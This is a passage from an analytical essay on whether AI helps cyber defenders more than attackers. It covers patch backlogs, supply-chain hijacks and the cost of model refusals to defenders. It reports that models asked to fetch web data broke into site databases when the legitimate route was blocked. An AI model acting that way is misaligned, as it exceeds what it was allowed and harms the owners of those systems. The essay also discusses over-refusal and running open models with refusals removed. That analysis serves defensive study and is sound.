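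Sam Jones, whose company Method Security builds AI systems for both attack and defence, shared her optimism but expected "a rocky road". He didn't believe, for example, that a water treatment plant with a single IT person and no security budget could protect itself effectively even with AI, and suggested that the government might have to install and manage the technology.

### Where the warnings conflict with de la Garza's claim

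Most of these warnings are about how much AI helps attackers, but defenders could still gain more from it. Suppose AI lets an attacker make 1,000 attempts instead of 500, but also lets the defender cut each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one break-in falls from over 99% to about 63%, so the defender is better off even though the attacker makes twice as many attempts. AISI's ranges and the laboratories' threat reports measure something like the increase in attempts. None of these sources measures how much AI helps defenders lower each attempt's chance of success, so their statements about the overall balance are judgements.

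De la Garza and the NCSC are also talking about different defenders. His experience comes from large banks and a technology company, while the NCSC is responsible for a whole country. As an invented example, suppose 100 organisations each face a 10% chance of a break-in this year, or 10 break-ins on average. If AI cuts the chance to 5% for the 10 richest and raises it to 12% for the other 90, the average rises to 11.3. AI would then favour defenders at the organisations De la Garza knows best, but the NCSC would still be right to warn the rest.

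The NCSC's long-term view is closer to de la Garza's than its warnings suggest. According to Martin's article on the annual review, it expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own or run the systems under attack, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The NCSC added that this advantage "is not a given" and would take investment and discipline. This supports de la Garza's conclusion but not his reason, since control over a network does not address the shortage of people to defend it.

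The main disagreement is about the next few years. De la Garza did not say when the value of AI would go more readily to defenders, but he predicted that AI would relieve security teams in 2026. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". In a later article on the rise in attacks, Martin says this is true at least in the short term.

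Chismon starts from de la Garza's own point that AI progresses fastest where a machine can check the answer. An AI agent attacking a system can tell whether it got in, and try again if it didn't. Much defensive work can't be checked this way. A failed attack may also do the attacker almost no harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business the defender is trying to protect. Chismon concludes that a person must weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which brings back the shortage of people that AI was supposed to relieve.

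He and Neuberger therefore disagree about how much defenders should automate now, though perhaps less than it seems. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action partly by how easily people can reverse it, and an account that has been switched off is usually easy to switch back on.

Chismon's argument is also weaker against the work that de la Garza most wants to automate. Reading alerts changes nothing on a live system, and Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. His argument applies more strongly when software closes alerts without human review, because a wrong decision produces no immediate sign of failure.

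## What are the strongest objections, and which does he concede?

De la Garza has made much of the case against his own claim. In posts from September 2025 to October 2026, he and his a16z colleagues argued that attacking has become almost free and that companies are adding software faster than anyone can monitor it. He has not withdrawn the claim that defenders gain more from AI, though, and parts of it withstand these objections.

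### Which side is short of money?

In his May 2024 podcast with Aboukhadijeh and colleagues, de la Garza said that many attackers face cost limits that a lot of blue teams don't. Sixteen months later, Aubakirova, de la Garza and Lackey wrote in *Breaking the Cybersecurity Kill Chain with AI* (2025) that "attackers operate at near-zero marginal cost" while defenders pay more for every control they add.

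Both statements can be true, because an attacker's budget is different from the cost of one more attempt. A gang with $50,000 is far poorer than a bank, but if AI lets it attack each company for $5, it can attack 10,000 of them. But the 2024 argument depends on small budgets limiting attackers, and they hardly do once attempts cost almost nothing.

Ezra and Zhang (2026), two of de la Garza's a16z colleagues, have since argued in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that attackers used to be limited by how much skilled labour an attack took. They cite a RAND study of more than 200 zero-days, in which professionals took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, the program that turns a flaw into access. Small organisations still suffered mass attacks, but hands-on attacks on them weren't worth the time. To take invented numbers, an attack that costs $20,000 in skilled labour and works one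 time in ten is profitable only if the victim is worth more than $200,000 to the attacker. If AI cuts the cost to $200, that threshold falls to $2,000.

Their main example began on 31 August 2026, when one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In total they broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, using a cheap open model.

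This counts against the labour argument as well as the cost argument, because it suggests that AI has eased a shortage of skilled attackers too.

A second interpretation could reconcile his statements. Aubakirova and colleagues criticised companies that add AI features to old products, and thought defenders who rebuilt their tools around AI could work at attackers' speed. That is plausible for reading alerts, where a model costs very little to run. But in *Patch or Die*, a message to a16z's portfolio companies, de la Garza and Lackey (2026) advised them to consider doubling security's share of technology spending, which they put at about 10% for the average enterprise. They also advised companies to "scale up agents not people". The extra money might clear a backlog of old flaws, after which defence could become cheaper. Still, this advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers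 are the side with the cost problem. Some of the money would also go to companies a16z has invested in.

Large companies can probably afford it. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 87% expected their security spending to rise. Nearly half expected to add staff in 2027 and only 4% expected to cut staff, which mildly supports de la Garza's forecast about hiring. The schools in the August attack have no such budgets. His 2024 point holds best for a rich defender facing an attacker who must spend heavily to get into that one network. His own later post supersedes it as a general account of attackers and defenders.

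### One success is enough

In a16z's December 2025 podcast, de la Garza said that an attacker needs only one success. Matt Knight replied that defenders now get unlimited attempts too, and that intruders who get some access still get "booted out".

The first depends on tools like Aardvark, which found the OpenSSH bug. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent reads a project's entire code and works out what the code has to protect. It then checks each new change for flaws. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger it in an isolated test environment. If that works, another OpenAI tool drafts a patch for a person to review.

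An attacker would follow the same steps as a defender until the patch. A defender can confirm that a bug in OpenSSH is real by finding an input that corrupts its memory in a test environment, and an attacker could use that input to start building an exploit. One speaker on a16z's policy podcast said the first steps of exploiting and defending a network "look exactly the same".

Defenders do have some advantages in this search. They can check their code before they release it, and they can read private code that attackers can't see. One fix also closes the flaw to every attacker on machines that install it. The search can cover a lot of code. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the agent, which OpenAI had renamed Codex Security by March 2026, scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 792 critical flaws.

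But unlimited attempts don't find everything. In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and its owner finds and fixes 92, an attacker whose tool misses the same flaws will find none of the remaining eight, while one with an equally good tool whose misses are unrelated will find about seven and may need only one. Knight's first reply therefore works best when defenders search first and both sides use similar models.

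His second reply is stronger. Aubakirova and colleagues organise their post around the "kill chain", a model introduced by the arms company Lockheed Martin in 2011 that divides an attack into stages the defender can interrupt. After getting in, an intruder typically has to set up a way to control the machine, move to other machines and reach something valuable, and the defender needs to catch the intruder only once. Suppose there are five such steps and the defender has an independent 30% chance of catching the intruder at each. The intruder completes all five about 17% of the time. If AI raises the defender's chance to 50% a step, that falls to about 3%.

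Knight had some evidence for this. In 2022 his team used an early GPT-4 to read more than 60,000 leaked messages, in Russian slang, from a criminal gang that had fallen apart. The gang kept losing access to the companies it broke into, because most of them found the intruders and removed them.

But those criminals worked at human speed. Catching an intruder at the fourth step helps only if the defender acts before the fifth, and agents that can break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds may not leave time for a person to approve a response. Knight's second reply therefore depends increasingly on software that acts without waiting for approval, as Neuberger proposed for suspicious accounts.

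### Finding a flaw does not fix it

OpenAI reported the OpenSSH bug and the program's maintainers patched it, but a patch protects only the machines on which it is installed. The US cyber security agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's 2026 study fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the number of flaws and expects AI to increase that number.

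Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed over a billion records from the security company Qualys, counting each copy of a flaw on each machine separately. Qualys's customers closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year. But the total had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years, and the number still open four weeks after CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed the flaw had grown from 31 million to 184 million. The share still open at four weeks fell from about 45% to 35% over that period, although it was 27% in 2024. Some of the growth may reflect Qualys scanning more machines, and Qualys has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells software that automates patching.

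Attackers have sped up much more. Ezra and Zhang cite figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. In 2025 the first attack came, on average, seven days before disclosure. Zero-days, which no customer could have patched in time, pull the average below zero, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit every flaw a week early. Historically, they exploited only about 6% of published flaws. Ezra and Zhang also point out that attacks were overtaking patches before AI agents existed. They argue that AI lets more people attack that quickly.

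Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, argues that much of the delay in patching has causes other than the staff shortages de la Garza expects AI to solve. A committee called a "change advisory board" approves changes to a company's systems, but an attacker using AI needs no such approval. Ellis also describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. AI could find that computer's flaws and still have no safe way to update it.

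The committees have their reasons, too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines (Ezra and Zhang, 2026, *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*).

The most troubling case for de la Garza came in October 2026. Researchers working through an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet had helped find critical flaws in PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites, according to Zhang and Colby. The flaws were more than ten years old, so AI-assisted defence was working as he had hoped. But details leaked before the fix was ready, and Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying exploits on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix was released. Hosting companies could block the attacks for their customers, but between 2.6 and 4.4 million PHP installations without that protection stayed exposed, most of them running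 versions that will never get a fix.

The organisations that fall furthest behind tend to own equipment they can't easily update. US electricity rules allow 35 days to evaluate a patch and another 35 to apply it. In one 2025 survey, 89% of hospital systems had connected devices with a flaw that attackers had already exploited. In October, attackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, mostly through controllers that no longer get updates.

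De la Garza ended the December 2025 podcast with a hope for organisations like these. Security had always been a rich person's game, he said, and it would be great if his local dentist could be as well protected as his investment bank. A dentist has no source code for Aardvark to scan and can't write a patch for an old X-ray machine. Realistically, the help would have to come from suppliers, who can update online software for every customer at once or block attacks before they reach customers, as the hosting companies did for PHP. That could make the dentist's booking system very secure without making the X-ray machine any safer. The dentist is also becoming less able to rely on being too small for attackers to bother with.

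De la Garza and Lackey came close to conceding the point in their October 2026 message. They urged companies to consider delaying new products until they had patched every flaw, and to switch off neglected systems. They also wanted to end "risk acceptance", in which a company formally decides to leave a flaw unfixed.

Their colleagues doubt that this is enough. Two weeks later Ezra and Zhang wrote that the gap "won't close by patching harder" and favoured protecting machines from outside. Lackey (2026), in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, is more hopeful and expects companies to start patching orders of magnitude faster, though he grants that much of the software they run has no maintainer. The gap is the strongest objection here to the idea that AI is already giving defenders the advantage, because AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them.

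### More software to defend

AI also adds to what defenders have to protect. De la Garza, Aubakirova and Lackey (2026) make this objection most fully in *Et Tu, Agent?*, written the week someone hijacked Axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million downloads a week. The attacker took over a maintainer's account and made Axios depend on a malicious package. Anyone who installed the new version also got a program that gave the attacker remote control, and the installer then deleted itself.

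According to the post, coding agents now choose and install packages with little human review, and choose badly, though it doesn't attribute the Axios attack to AI. It cites a study of more than 117,000 changes to the packages that projects depend on, in which AI agents picked versions with known flaws 50% more often than people did. That increase is relative, so if people picked flawed versions 2% of the time, agents would do so 3% of the time. But agents also work faster, and an agent that made twice as many changes as a person at that rate would bring in three times as many flawed versions.

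In another study that de la Garza and colleagues cite, nearly 20% of the software packages that AI models recommended did not exist, and 43% of the invented names came up consistently. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names and wait for an AI agent to install it. When one researcher uploaded a harmless package under a commonly invented name, it got 30,000 downloads within weeks.

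Attackers can also break in through security tools. In another attack that spring, intruders tampered with Trivy, a popular program that scans software for flaws, and stole passwords and access keys from the systems that ran it. They used these to spread to four more software distribution systems within eight days.

De la Garza and colleagues offer Socket as evidence that defenders can keep up. Socket, which they identify as an a16z portfolio company, flagged the malicious package six minutes after it appeared. They call this roughly 63,000 times faster than an industry average of 267 days, but the two figures don't measure the same thing.

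| What happened | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socket's detection | the malicious package appears | Socket flags it | 6 minutes |
| "Industry average" | a supply-chain breach occurs | someone detects the breach | 267 days |
| The Axios attack | the hijacked version appears | the package registry removes it | about 3 hours |
| The malware's first contact | a machine installs it | it reaches the attacker's server | within 89 seconds |

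Socket's figure is the time one company took to notice a suspicious package in a public registry, while the 267 days are an average over breaches, some of which attackers took great care to hide. A fairer comparison is with the length of the Axios attack, which was about three hours. Socket's detection time is still impressive, at roughly a thirtieth of that.

Socket's early warning also depended partly on luck. The attacker published the malicious package about 22 minutes before the hijacked version of Axios. Socket flagged the package within six minutes, 16 minutes before anyone could install the two together. If the attacker had published both at once, six minutes would have been long enough to infect many machines. De la Garza and colleagues also don't report how many harmless packages Socket flags, and frequent false alarms would recreate the pile of unread alerts that he wants AI to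 clear.

De la Garza has conceded the larger objection, that AI also adds systems to protect. In *Why social engineering now works on machines*, a conversation with Webster, the founder of an AI testing company, he said every corporate customer he talks to is building something with agents. By October 2026 he and Lackey were warning that "every AI agent is an insider threat". If, for example, AI halves the work of protecting each system but the number of systems triples, the security team has 50% more work.

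This undercuts his 2024 prediction that things would get markedly better, since a company can gain from AI security tools and still be less secure than before it deployed its agents. It does not refute his claim that those tools help defenders more than attackers. Companies could deploy fewer agents, but the security team rarely makes that decision.

### Models that attack and models that refuse

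In August 2026 de la Garza hosted two conversations about models that can hack. His guests on the first were Aboukhadijeh of Socket and Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security, another a16z investment, which looks for leaked passwords and access keys. In its episode notes, a16z describes models that have gone from finding flaws to exploiting them, and a shrinking gap between the two. It also warns of AI systems taking "the path of least resistance". Truffle had already seen similar behavior when it asked Claude Opus 4.6 and other models to fetch basic information from websites and blocked the legitimate route. The models broke into the sites' databases without being asked to attack anything.

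Leaked passwords make this worse, because an agent that finds one doesn't need to exploit a flaw. a16z wrote in *Investing in Truffle Security* (2021) that a leaked secret of this sort was central to almost every large breach it studied. Faster patching would not have stopped those breaches.

The second conversation, with Max Pollard of Cotool and Nick Warner of Neo, a start-up whose first funding round a16z led, took place at the security conference Black Hat and dealt with a problem for defenders. AI companies train their models to refuse requests that look like hacking, but as a16z (2026) wrote when posting the talk, the Hugging Face break-in showed that "defenders have to ask models the same questions attackers do". An investigator may need to find out what malware does or how an exploit worked, and the model has no easy way to distinguish the investigator from an attacker.

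Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, argues that researchers have measured how often models help attackers but have mostly ignored how often they refuse to help defenders. Refusals burden defenders more, because an attacker can run an open model with its refusals removed. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a technology supplier's blog post from July 2026, concludes that blanket refusals on hosted models do little to stop determined attackers while "reliably obstructing defense". The post doesn't call for abolishing safeguards. They probably still hinder less capable criminals, such as the ransomware sellers who depend on AI because they can't code.

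Defenders can work around this obstacle more easily than they can replace old equipment. AI companies can give vetted security teams fuller access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and Lackey writes that specially trained models now allow red-team testing without refusals. Teams can also run open models on their own machines. But they need to arrange these options before an attack, and the understaffed teams that de la Garza most wants AI to help are the least likely to have done so.
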